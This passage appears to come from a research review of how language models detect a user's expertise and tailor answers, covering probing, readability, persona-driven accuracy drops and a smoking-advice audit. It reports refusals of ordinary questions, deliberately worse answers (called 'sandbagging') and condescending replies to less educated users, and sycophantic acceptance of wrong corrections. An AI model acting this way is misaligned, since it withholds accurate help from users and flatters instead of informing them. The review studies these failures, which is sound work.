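An error of 0.398 is less than half a step and much lower than 1.162. Typing accounts for only a small part of the drop, because the text-only version already reached 0.488. IDL is also a weak baseline, since always guessing "novice" would have beaten it.

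The ten labelled examples probably account for much of the model's accuracy. Someone who has called themselves a novice on ten questions is likely to do so on the next one. In one case that Park and colleagues print, the model's stated reason for choosing "beginner" begins with the user's level on other questions. Their main comparison has no baseline that repeats each person's usual level, so it is hard to know how much the model adds. Errors were larger when the examples came from other people, as they would for a new user.

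Information about how users typed helped the model judge their expertise in some cases. One self-described expert in computer science asked to be told everything about two methods of scheduling tasks. From the text alone, the model took the broad request as a sign of a novice, but it changed its judgement to "expert" when it also had data showing fast, even typing of the technical terms. In another case, fluent typing alone made a beginner in chemistry look proficient. Typing also depends on tiredness and familiarity with the keyboard, and the students reported their own expertise rather than being tested on it.

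Even with a long record of someone's messages, models estimate that person's knowledge imprecisely. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave seven models the workplace chat logs of 27 people. The models picked out terms from the logs and estimated how well each person knew them, and the people rated their own knowledge separately. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average gap between estimate and self-rating ranged from 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 did hardly better than GPT-4o. Errors tended to be large for people who had sent very few messages, but beyond that point more messages did not steadily reduce them. Much workplace chat consists of greetings and arrangements, which contain few clues to expertise.

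### Signs of expertise inside the model

A model might register a user's level without reporting it when asked. Researchers look for this by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the user from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, using conversations in which language models played users with a given education, age, gender or income. The education probe picked the right one of three levels 96% of the time. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on only the wording of the same conversations, and it was right 97% of the time. The wording revealed the invented users' education in almost every conversation, so a probe could succeed just by picking up their vocabulary. As Garg notes, the model may still have an internal picture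 of its user, but the probe's accuracy can't establish that. A fair test would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the user's education.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, fed three small open models sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and others in which the speaker is just starting out. The average activation for the expert sentences minus the average for the novice ones gives a direction, e. The researchers score how expert a user appears to the model by how far its activation h lies along that direction:

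score = (h · e) ÷ ‖e‖

They can also steer the model by adding αe to h, where α sets the strength and sign of the steering.

The models answered questions from 20 occupations. The score was higher when the user claimed a job relevant to the question (for example, when a developer asked about code) than when the job was unrelated. Pushing the models along the direction raised the reading level of their answers, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it, most clearly in the two larger models. The direction is therefore connected to how the models write, but these artificial pushes don't show how much ordinary answers depend on it.

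The score also shifted with details unrelated to expertise, such as the user's income, and it generally shifted more than the reading level did. Apparently a model can register a difference between two users and still write similarly to both.

### Does reading difficulty follow the user?

The simplest way to look for adjustment is to compare the difficulty of the question with that of the answer. *Do LLMs Implicitly Determine the Suitable Text Difficulty for Users?* (Gobara, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) did this with 1,000 exchanges from the programming site Stack Overflow and 260 chats between teachers and students, using prompts that didn't mention the user's level. On Stack Overflow, several chat models wrote harder answers to harder questions, and the correlation was sometimes stronger than in human replies. The correlation was weaker in the teacher-student chats, and negative for some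 open models.

Gobara and colleagues didn't check whether the answers suited what the users could understand. Difficult topics lead to difficult questions and answers even without tailoring. Models also copy the style of the text they are given. According to *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), they often match the other speaker's style at least as closely as people do. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) reports that in real ChatGPT conversations, the models adapted to the users' wording more than the users adapted to theirs.

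This imitation can work against a user. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying quality, keeping the meaning roughly constant, and collected answers from 34 open models. Spelling and grammar mistakes mostly didn't carry over into the answers, and reading ease changed most among the surface features. But requests with weaker organisation and vocabulary got answers with the same weaknesses. When one quality of the request improved by a point on a four-point scale, the answer's overall quality rose by up to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. A surgeon writing in English as a second language could therefore get a poorer answer for reasons unrelated to their medical expertise.

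In other tests, which tell the model the reader's level, models usually adjust in the right direction but not always far enough. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), GPT and Claude models wrote more complex medical explanations for more educated users, but the text overall stayed at roughly a 9th- to 13th-grade level, above the 6th to 8th grade that public health guidance commonly recommends. *ELI-Why* (2025) asked GPT-4 to explain things to readers with an elementary, high school or graduate education, and the explanations fitted the intended group only half the time. They grew longer and used more complex words as the level rose, but their grade-level scores often overlapped between groups.

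Newer models control length very well but other features less reliably. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tested whether answers to 459 questions became more complex as the stated audience became more expert. For two of the steps between audiences, GPT-5.1 always gave the more expert audience a longer answer, but it used more jargon in 93% of cases for one step and only 44% for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used more jargon in 100% and 74% of cases for the same two steps.

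Adjustment can also fade during a conversation. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) prompted models to tutor at a beginner, intermediate or advanced level in simulated chats. The tutors' language clearly differed in difficulty at first, but it became harder at all three levels as the chats went on, and the differences shrank. Models may also adjust little when a user is confused. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), people indicated in 14 dialogues that they hadn't understood an explanation. The model's text then became 6.8% less difficult on average, with a standard deviation of about 31%. Explanations of sleep and black holes became easier to read, while those of the board game Quarto became much harder. With so few dialogues, this is weak evidence of any adjustment.

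### What a wrong guess does to the evidence

When a model has to infer the user's level, its mistakes hide some of the tailoring. Suppose its answers depend only on its guess. Let E be the average reading grade of the answers it writes for people it takes to be experts, and N the average for people it takes to be novices. Let h be the share of real experts whom it takes for experts, and f the share of real novices whom it takes for experts. The difference between the answers that real experts and real novices receive is then

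(h − f) × (E − N)

In a hypothetical example, a model writes at grade 14 for users it takes to be experts and at grade 8 for users it takes to be novices. It correctly identifies 70% of experts but mistakes 30% of novices for experts. The average difference between its answers to actual experts and novices is therefore (0.7 − 0.3) × 6, or 2.4 grades, even though it adjusts by six grades based on its guess. If its guesses were no better than chance, it would take experts and novices to be experts equally often, and the average difference would be zero. When a study finds no difference, researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether the model failed to recognise the user's level or recognised it and didn't adjust.

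The same calculation works for counts of facts, but the averages hide the fact that 30% of novices in the example get exactly the answer an expert would get, without any explanations and warnings the model leaves out for experts. A factual floor would protect these users most.

Mistakes in the researchers' labels can have the opposite effect and make a chatbot seem to tailor its answers. A labelling model may call a user an expert because they use long technical words. If the chatbot repeats those words, its answers will seem to follow the user's expertise even if it has only copied their style.

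Stating the user's level in the prompt avoids most of these problems, as long as the model accepts it. The results then apply to users who state their level, and they probably exaggerate how differently the model treats novices and experts who don't.

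## Does a user's stated level change whether the answer is correct?

When users state their level, the model doesn't have to guess it, and researchers can check whether its answers stay correct. Akpinar and colleagues did this with five collections of factual questions. TriviaQA and SimpleQA both contain questions with short factual answers, but SimpleQA's are much harder. PubMedQA has yes-no-maybe questions about biomedical research, and GPQA has expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In TabFact, the model decides whether a statement agrees with a table from Wikipedia.

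Six models answered the questions without a persona, with a persona suited to the question, and with a random persona from a public collection. One random persona was an aspiring shipbroker asking where Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine. Random personas significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset and never significantly raised it. They lowered all six models' accuracy on PubMedQA, where Claude Sonnet 3 fell from 40% to 18%. Suitable personas significantly raised accuracy in four combinations and significantly lowered it in two.

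The random personas differ from the suitable ones in relevance but not necessarily in expertise, since a shipbroker may know a lot about ships. To study the user's level, Akpinar and colleagues gave three Claude models personas graded by authority and reading level.

### Authority and reading level

The authority personas all have a reason to ask the question but differ in standing, like the high school student, the graduate student and the medical historian described earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last column lists the differences between levels that were significant in McNemar's test (p < 0.05).

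| Model | Questions | No persona | High | Medium | Low | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3 | SimpleQA | 12.17 | 8.37 | 10.69 | 10.38 | High below medium and low |
| Sonnet 3 | PubMedQA | 40.17 | 44.62 | 46.60 | 49.20 | High below low |
| Sonnet 3 | GPQA | 31.21 | 37.81 | 34.85 | 33.03 | High above low |
| Sonnet 3 | TabFact | 80.60 | 82.61 | 82.31 | 81.11 | None |
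| Sonnet 3 | TriviaQA | 87.60 | 84.16 | 86.90 | 86.19 | High below medium and low |
| Haiku 3.5 | SimpleQA | 13.06 | 9.48 | 9.88 | 9.98 | None |
| Haiku 3.5 | PubMedQA | 44.99 | 48.58 | 45.98 | 46.48 | High above medium |
| Haiku 3.5 | GPQA | 36.90 | 40.77 | 38.95 | 37.81 | None |
| Haiku 3.5 | TabFact | 80.00 | 78.49 | 79.40 | 79.30 | None |
| Haiku 3.5 | TriviaQA | 89.53 | 88.74 | 89.35 | 89.86 | None |
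| Sonnet 3.5 | SimpleQA | 31.53 | 27.69 | 29.71 | 30.31 | None |
| Sonnet 3.5 | PubMedQA | 53.15 | 56.24 | 55.87 | 57.60 | None |
| Sonnet 3.5 | GPQA | 54.67 | 51.25 | 54.67 | 51.71 | None |
| Sonnet 3.5 | TabFact | 87.24 | 87.44 | 87.74 | 88.74 | None |
| Sonnet 3.5 | TriviaQA | 92.78 | 92.90 | 92.29 | 92.80 | None |

For Sonnet 3.5, authority made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the five collections. The older Sonnet 3 varied more, but not in a consistent direction: it did worse for high-authority users on three collections and better for them on GPQA. Of the 45 comparisons behind this table, seven were significant, six of them from Sonnet 3. Chance alone would produce about two.

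The test could still have missed modest effects. Sonnet 3.5's largest gap, 3.4 points on GPQA, amounts to only 15 of the 439 questions.

Reading level made more difference.

| Model | Questions | Advanced | Developing | Foundational | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3 | SimpleQA | 10.18 | 10.58 | 8.06 | Foundational below both |
| Sonnet 3 | PubMedQA | 40.79 | 41.16 | 31.03 | Foundational below both |
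| Sonnet 3 | GPQA | 35.99 | 28.93 | 32.57 | Advanced above developing |
| Sonnet 3 | TabFact | 80.90 | 81.91 | 80.50 | None |
| Sonnet 3 | TriviaQA | 85.40 | 87.53 | 84.38 | Developing above both |
| Haiku 3.5 | SimpleQA | 9.47 | 9.37 | 9.87 | None |
| Haiku 3.5 | PubMedQA | 43.88 | 45.36 | 44.50 | None |
| Haiku 3.5 | GPQA | 38.50 | 38.72 | 38.95 | None |
| Haiku 3.5 | TabFact | 79.30 | 79.10 | 77.79 | None |
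| Haiku 3.5 | TriviaQA | 90.37 | 89.76 | 90.26 | None |
| Sonnet 3.5 | SimpleQA | 29.91 | 31.12 | 28.50 | Foundational below developing |
| Sonnet 3.5 | PubMedQA | 52.16 | 54.76 | 51.05 | Developing above both |
| Sonnet 3.5 | GPQA | 53.76 | 53.99 | 48.52 | Foundational below both |
| Sonnet 3.5 | TabFact | 87.64 | 88.54 | 86.83 | Foundational below developing |
| Sonnet 3.5 | TriviaQA | 92.60 | 93.10 | 92.49 | None |

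On GPQA, Sonnet 3.5 answered 48.52% of questions correctly for foundational readers and 53.76% for advanced ones, a difference of 23 questions. It also scored significantly lower for foundational readers than it did without a persona. The foundational level had the lower score in every significant difference between it and another level. Akpinar and colleagues report that the Sonnet models often gave users who seemed less capable a wrong answer or redirected them to simpler content.

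But a foundational reader is a more extreme case than a novice. The level covers children who are just learning to read, and the persona for the Aschoff question is a young student who likes learning about famous doctors. Such a child is unlikely to ask a graduate-level chemistry question, so the drop on GPQA may partly come from an implausible pairing of user and question, as with the shipbroker. Sonnet 3.5's accuracy barely fell on TriviaQA, whose questions a child might plausibly ask.

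The user's attitude mattered much more than their authority. Akpinar and colleagues also wrote sceptical personas, such as a historian who demands primary sources, and credulous ones, such as a casual reader who believes anything on Wikipedia. On SimpleQA, Sonnet 3.5's accuracy fell from 31.53% without a persona to 16.01% for sceptics and 14.50% for credulous users. On PubMedQA, it fell from 53.15% to 39.68% for sceptics and 41.41% for credulous users. On TriviaQA, Sonnet 3 answered 78.30% of questions correctly for sceptics but 49.39% for credulous users, whom it often lectured instead of answering. A persona that combines little knowledge with a trusting attitude could therefore make a model look biased against novices when the attitude causes most of the drop.

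### More complex language, similar accuracy

Akpinar and colleagues also had a model judge label the style of the answers, and they report the ratings for TriviaQA. Answers to high-authority users consistently used more complex language, although the questions were simple, but Sonnet 3.5's accuracy stayed between 92.3% and 92.9% at all three authority levels. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of style and correctness, because both measurements come from the same answers. Haiku 3.5 was also about equally accurate at every level, whereas Sonnet 3's accuracy was two to three percentage points lower for high-authority users.

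The accuracy figures for TriviaQA don't depend on the judge, because a program matched each answer against a list of accepted ones. The style labels are less certain, because the judge could see the persona. The judge was also Sonnet 3.5, so it rated some of its own answers. A readability formula applied to the answers alone would have been a useful check on the labels.

The judge's ratings of how well an answer suited the user's expertise seem to depend partly on the question. On TriviaQA, answers to low-authority users got better ratings than answers to high-authority users. A trivia answer such as a river's name is complete whoever asks, so a model could add little to suit a professor.

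Sonnet 3.5 already scores 93% on TriviaQA, so the comparison can't show much about harder questions, where reading level did matter, or about which facts the correct answers include.

### How a persona leads to a wrong answer

To find out why models failed, Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which adding a random persona changed whether the answer was correct. One of the researchers labelled the cases with Sonnet 3.5. The most common label, given to 868 cases, was for a model replying that it didn't know the answer. In 565 cases the model responded that the question didn't fit the user, and in 206 it refused to answer for that reason. For example, when the persona was a Colombian swimmer and the question was which boat builder invented the hovercraft, the model replied that the question seemed unrelated to the swimmer's background. Without the persona, it correctly named Christopher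 Cockerell.

Less often, the model responded to the user's presumed intentions. When a safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, it refused to answer and warned about illegal activities instead. In 35 cases the model took on the user's identity. For example, an orthodontist who asked about a river was told that "my knowledge is focused on dentistry".

The sample contained only cases where correctness changed, and one case could have several labels, so these counts are not failure rates. The counts also come from random personas, so they don't show how often models treat novices this way.

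Adopting the user's identity could particularly harm a model's accuracy when the user is a beginner. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026), GPT-5.6's accuracy fell to 32% when it was told to answer as a beginner student, but stayed above 96% with instructions such as "answer at 40%". The beginner persona was assigned, but a model that mistook a user's "I'm a beginner" for such an instruction might lose accuracy in the same way.

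A short instruction can prevent many of these failures. Akpinar and colleagues told the Claude models that they were objective question-answering assistants meant to give accurate, clear and concise answers. This instruction reduced the effect of random personas on Sonnet 3.5's SimpleQA accuracy from a 22% change, relative to its accuracy without a persona, to 0.3%. It helped Sonnet 3 less, reducing the change from 89% to 58%. Sonnet 3.5 still did worse on GPQA for foundational readers with the instruction, which was included in all the tests of authority and reading level.

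### Earlier findings on less educated users

Concern about weaker answers for less educated users goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which used "sandbagging" to mean a model's tendency to endorse misconceptions when the user seems poorly educated. According to *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), that study compared only "very educated" and "very uneducated" users on a single set of questions, used models that were not publicly available, and did not report how those models performed without a description of the user.

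Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested models with and without a short user biography before each question, using 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and 1,000 school science questions (SciQ). On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all gave significantly fewer correct answers when the biography described a less educated user than when there was no biography. On SciQ, the drop was significant for Claude but not for GPT-4.

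The biographies differed in much more than education. The educated native speaker was a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate who played the violin. The less educated one was Jimmy, from a small Texas town, who "didn't get much schoolin'" and liked fishing. Jimmy's biography was written in dialect, so a model could have reacted to his English or to a stereotype.

In a further test, Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore matched the biographies in language, hobbies and other details and varied only education, for one pair of users from the United States and another from Iran. These are the percentages of correct answers on SciQ:

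| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.17 | 95.40 | 96.20 | 96.00 | 95.40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.60 | 94.10 | 91.70 | 94.80 | 69.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.70 | 67.44 | 74.27 | 76.98 | 66.03 |

Adding a biography did not significantly change GPT-4's scores here or on TruthfulQA. Claude did slightly worse for the less educated American and far worse for the less educated Iranian. Llama 3 lost accuracy with every biography and did better for the less educated American than for the educated one, so having any biography at all seems to have hurt it. Only Claude's results gave clear evidence that low education itself reduced accuracy, and the size of that effect varied greatly with the user's country.

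Some of the failures were refusals. In the main experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It told one Russian villager that a question about ovulation was unrelated to the fishing and cars he had mentioned. This response resembles the swimmer's case. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users.

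Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may cause some of this. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm their beliefs. A model might then learn to give such answers to users who seem uneducated. The researchers did not test this explanation in their experiments.

The later results support these findings only in part. Akpinar and colleagues also found lower accuracy for users with a very low reading level, but Sonnet 3.5 did about as well for a high school student as for a senior specialist. The three models Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers are a poor guide to current systems, even though the paper was published in conference proceedings in March 2026 and MIT News (2026) wrote of "leading AI models" in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information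 to vulnerable users*.

### Expertise shown by the wording of the question

A user can also sound like an expert without claiming to be one. In *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations*, Rahman and Lybarger (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 350 health questions from Reddit in eight styles, including those of an elementary school pupil, a graduate student, a layperson and a medical expert. Ten open models answered the original and rewritten questions, and GPT-4o compared their answers with expert answers to the original questions.

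Expert wording lowered answer quality more than lay wording did. The best model in each of the four families scored between 0.56 and 0.62 for correctness on the original questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lay wording reduced these scores by 0.02 to 0.04, and expert wording by 0.05 to 0.11. In all ten models, the average loss across four quality criteria was larger for formal and specialised styles than for simple and informal ones. If models simply gave better answers to people who sound knowledgeable, we would expect the opposite.

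Some of the loss may come from the rewriting, which could have removed information that the model needed. The elementary version of one question cut it from 364 words to 96 and said only that the mother had "hurt" her foot, when surgeons had reattached it after an accident. Human checkers judged that about 87% of a sample of rewrites kept the meaning fully and another 12.5% kept it partly, though even a partial loss matters in a medical question.

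The scoring may also have favoured the original questions, since the experts had answered those and not the rewrites. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.36 with those of medical students, who agreed only moderately among themselves (0.47). An average difference of a few hundredths is therefore hard to interpret, though the consistent ranking of styles is better evidence.

In real use, questions that differ in wording often also differ in the information they contain. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) notes that patients tend to ask short questions in everyday words and leave out important clinical details, while medical exam questions include all the details needed. If a clinician's question gets a better answer than a patient's, the extra details may be the reason.

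### Giving way to an educated user

A model may drop a correct answer when the user objects. The blog post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* tests whether the model's estimate of the user's education affects this. It uses 1,000 grade-school arithmetic problems that Llama-2-13B-chat had answered correctly. After each answer, the user insists on a wrong one. The experimenter pushed the model's activations towards or away from "college-educated", using the directions that Chen and colleagues had found with their probes. In a second test, the user gave the right answer after the model had given a wrong one.

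| Condition | Accepted a wrong correction | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 62% | 86% |
| Towards educated | 97% | 99.5% |
| Towards uneducated | 39% | 64% |

A random push of the same size made no difference. Without a push, the model accepted right corrections 24 points more often than wrong ones. When it treated the user as educated, the difference shrank to 2.5 points, so it was agreeing with almost everything. When it treated the user as uneducated, it rejected more than a third of their valid corrections. One reader of the post objected that deferring to competent users is sensible, since a coding assistant should give more weight to a good programmer's disagreement. That defence seems not to fit these results, because the model accepted wrong corrections almost as often as right ones from users it treated as educated, even though they gave no argument and it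 could have checked the arithmetic.

The experiment used one old model and altered its internal state instead of having the user say how educated they were. Given Garg's results, the direction might represent vocabulary instead of education.

Effects are much smaller in tests where users state their expertise. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed this by no more than 4.4% in any model. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put more than 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models, including Google's Gemma 4. Users gave an opinion and called themselves an expert in the subject, an expert in another subject or not an expert. Accuracy varied by at most 0.02 between these versions. By contrast, when the opinion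 was wrong, replacing "I think" with "we think" and asking what "we" think the answer is reduced average accuracy to 0.28, which was 0.29 lower than with no opinion.

Users in that study gave their opinion along with the question. Authority seems to matter more when the objection comes after the model has answered. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) let seven models choose an answer to a multiple-choice question and then suggested a new, incorrect option. When the suggestion was neutral, GPT-5.4 switched in 7% to 20% of cases, depending on the subject. Models were generally more likely to switch when the suggestion came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. GPT-5.4 showed this effect on economics questions where it was already uncertain, but not on those where it gave the same answer every time. The physician and the economists are third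 parties, though, so this doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would treat a user who claims to be a physician or an economist.

Guo and colleagues argue that a tool for physicians should accept corrections more readily than a tool for patients. That makes sense when the physician knows something about the case that the model doesn't, but less sense for a settled fact or a calculation, where the model can check the objection itself.

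### Following preferences without losing the facts

Tailoring often means following a preference, such as one for short answers or practical examples. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured the breakage rate, which is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the preference but incorrectly with it. Among fourteen models, the rate ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B to 26% for Mistral-7B.

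Breakage rates overstate the harm to accuracy because they ignore wrong answers that become right. Part of the 5% may also be run-to-run variation.

The effect also depended on the kind of preference. On the short questions of TruthfulQA, requests for clarity and brevity turned the fewest correct answers into wrong ones, while requests for context or practical examples did so more often. On questions that need complex reasoning, a preference for brevity could cut out necessary steps. Designers often request examples for novices and terse answers for experts, so either kind of tailoring might reduce accuracy on some questions. However, Okite and colleagues tested preferences, not levels of expertise. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a similar problem with stored user profiles and chat histories, which can make a model more likely to give false answers that fit the user.

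Okite and colleagues address this problem by having one model instance answer the question without seeing the preference, and a second adapt the answer to it. Among questions the model initially answered correctly, this lowered the share on which it either got the answer wrong or ignored the preference from 9.0% to 6.5% for Llama 3 70B and from 26.1% to 18.9% for Mixtral-8x7B. The same approach could work for expertise, with one correct answer adapted into a beginner's version and an expert's version. The adapted answers would still need checking, because a rewrite can omit a warning even if it keeps the conclusion.

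## Do beginners and experts get different facts?

Accuracy scores don't measure what a correct answer leaves out, so Yousefi and colleagues counted the facts in each answer. Their audit of smoking advice is the most direct evidence so far on whether models give different facts to people who claim expertise.

### How the smoking audit worked

The twelve personas combine four ages (16, 21, 40 and 68) with three levels of expertise: novice, informed and expert. Among the 40-year-olds, the novice is the office manager, the informed user has read about ways to quit and tried a few patches, and the expert is the pulmonologist. The other experts are a retired pharmacist, a pre-med student who understands how nicotine binds to receptors, and a 16-year-old volunteer at a clinic that helps people quit.

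Each persona, including the 68-year-olds, asked the same four questions: how to quit smoking, how to quit with gummies, how to quit with a necklace, and how to quit while pregnant. Gummies and necklaces are not approved methods. The researchers put the questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 in April and May 2026. They ran every combination of model, persona and question five times without further instructions and five times with a system prompt, which makes 6 × 12 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 2,880 answers. A keyword search then counted how many of the seven kinds of fact described earlier appeared in each answer.

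### Experts got fewer facts from five of the six models

Without the system prompt, these were the average numbers of facts out of seven. For the two Gemini models, Yousefi and colleagues give only the difference.

| Model | Novices | Experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.17 | 2.74 | −1.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.42 | 3.44 | −0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | −0.53 |
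| Grok 4.3 | 6.30 | 5.78 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | −0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.72 | 4.92 | +0.20 |

For both Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, most of the drop in the number of facts came between informed users and experts. Sonnet's average across all three levels was 3.65, so informed users must have received about 4.0 facts, nearly as many as novices. The same calculation gives about 4.2 for Haiku.

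The fact that five of six models lean the same way is weak evidence by itself. If expertise made no difference and each model's result were a coin toss, at least five of the six would still agree about 22% of the time. The researchers also tested significance only for the effects of the system prompt, not for the gaps between novices and experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap of a third of a fact could easily be noise. Claude Sonnet's gap is much harder to attribute to chance, because its experts received about a third fewer facts than its novices, averaged over 80 answers for each group.

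Claude Sonnet mentioned prescription drugs, health risks and quit lines (phone services that coach people who want to quit) noticeably less often to experts. But the gap in drug names must come almost entirely from the 16-year-old. Sonnet named a prescription drug in 97% of its 60 answers to the three 40-year-olds, so at most two of those answers lacked one, and the pulmonologist got a drug name in at least 18 of 20 answers. The same calculation holds for the retired pharmacist. Adult experts therefore missed out mainly on other facts, such as the health risks and the quit line.

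Novices received more facts, and all six models also referred them to a doctor or another authority more often than they referred experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of its answers to novices and 26% of those to experts. The figures were 61% and 9% for Claude Haiku, and 14% and 3% for GPT-5.5. Yousefi and colleagues describe these as cases where the model redirects the user instead of answering, but their program counts any answer with a phrase such as "talk to your doctor", including answers that are otherwise complete.

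### Did experts get the same facts in denser prose?

The answer lengths count against the idea that experts got the same facts in compressed form. The Claude models' answers to experts were no shorter than their answers to novices. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to experts were longer on average (1,151 words versus 1,093) but contained fewer of the listed facts. GPT-5.5's answers to experts were 45% longer (562 words versus 388) but contained only 0.2 more facts.

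Dense prose can also keep the search terms. In one answer written under the system prompt, Claude Sonnet advised the pulmonologist that "combination NRT (patch + short-acting), varenicline, or bupropion remain first-line" (NRT is nicotine replacement therapy). The answer scored five out of seven, though it is terse and technical.

If the experts' answers were as long but contained fewer listed facts, the remaining space could have gone to more detail on fewer topics, which the count doesn't measure, or to advice that isn't on the list. Without the system prompt, one of Claude Sonnet's answers to the pulmonologist included the claims that "healthcare providers who smoke often have significant shame that becomes a barrier" and that clinical knowledge offers no protection. This answer named a prescription drug but scored only two out of seven. Its advice about shame earned no credit, although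 that advice is substance and may be the most useful part of the answer for someone who has hidden a habit from colleagues for years.

The length data therefore make pure compression unlikely, but we can't tell from them whether experts received less substance or different substance. To find out, Yousefi and colleagues suggest having human readers score a sample, then using a language model to score the rest if its scores match theirs.

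That check would need to compare the reasons for verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) examined whether model judges and clinicians find the same gaps in medical answers. In one case both rated an answer incomplete, but the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model's was missing advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A model judge can therefore match a clinician's verdict that an answer for an expert is incomplete and still misidentify what is missing.

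### Expertise, occupation and smoking history

Other differences between the personas could also explain the missing facts. All three adult experts admit that their behavior conflicts with what they know: the pulmonologist smokes in secret, the pharmacist has never managed to quit, and the pre-med student is struggling to. The novices describe ordinary habits, such as a pack a day for 15 years. A model might respond to the experts' conflict with encouragement and advice about motivation, which earn no points. The 16-year-old expert, however, never mentions smoking before asking how to quit.

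Occupation is particularly hard to separate from expertise because it is one of the main signs of it. Fuentes and Mueller found that a stated job alone can shift a model's internal measure of the user's expertise. But a profession also implies an income and a social position, so auditors who use job titles can't attribute the whole effect to knowledge.

A better-controlled study could follow the design of *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), an audit of financial advice that kept everything about a household the same except its answer to a question about risk tolerance. Changing that answer moved the recommended share of stocks by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while asking the same prompt twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The researchers also reworded the prompt in three ways for 100 households, and the average change for Claude Sonnet 5.5 stayed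 between 11.8 and 13.4 points. Risk tolerance ought to affect the advice, so the change isn't an error in itself. The same design would work for expertise if a statement about the user's knowledge replaced the answer about risk.

### Evidence from addiction, finance and law

Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in a second health study, *Who's Asking? Simulating Role-Based Questions for Conversational AI Evaluation*. They took 5,107 questions from an online forum about recovery from opioid addiction and had a model rewrite each one as a patient, a caregiver and a practitioner might ask it, usually without naming the role. They put the resulting 15,321 questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used a classifier to score how much guidance each answer contained.

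The guidance score was 15% lower for patients and 23% lower for caregivers than for a neutral version of the question, and did not change significantly for practitioners. Answers to patients and caregivers were also more supportive and at least 24% easier to read, so both substance and style changed. The models refused 15% of patients' questions, 9% of caregivers' and 5% of practitioners', compared with 8% of the neutral ones. Much of the difference comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 38% of patients' questions, while GPT-4o rarely refused anyone.

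The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In Kaur and colleagues' study, patients describe their own suffering and practitioners ask about other people. In the smoking audit, every user is a smoker asking about quitting, and the experts reveal the most awkward circumstances. If models give more comfort and less information to people who reveal distress, patients would get fewer facts in the first study and experts would get fewer in the second. Neither study tested this explanation, and it would not account for the 16-year-old expert, who reveals no distress. The possibility still suggests that an audit of expertise should keep the emotional content of the question constant.

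In finance, users with less knowledge got advice that would leave them somewhat poorer. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) collected requests for advice from survey respondents, had GPT-5.2 answer them, and simulated the results of following the advice throughout a working life. Advice to respondents who missed at least one of five financial-knowledge questions led to $46,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than advice to those who answered all five correctly, mainly because the model recommended putting 1.64 percentage points less into stocks. However, the two groups also asked about different things. The researchers tested the effects of gender and race by changing only the label on a request, but they did not do this for financial knowledge. The result therefore doesn't show that the model would answer the same question differently for a self-described beginner.

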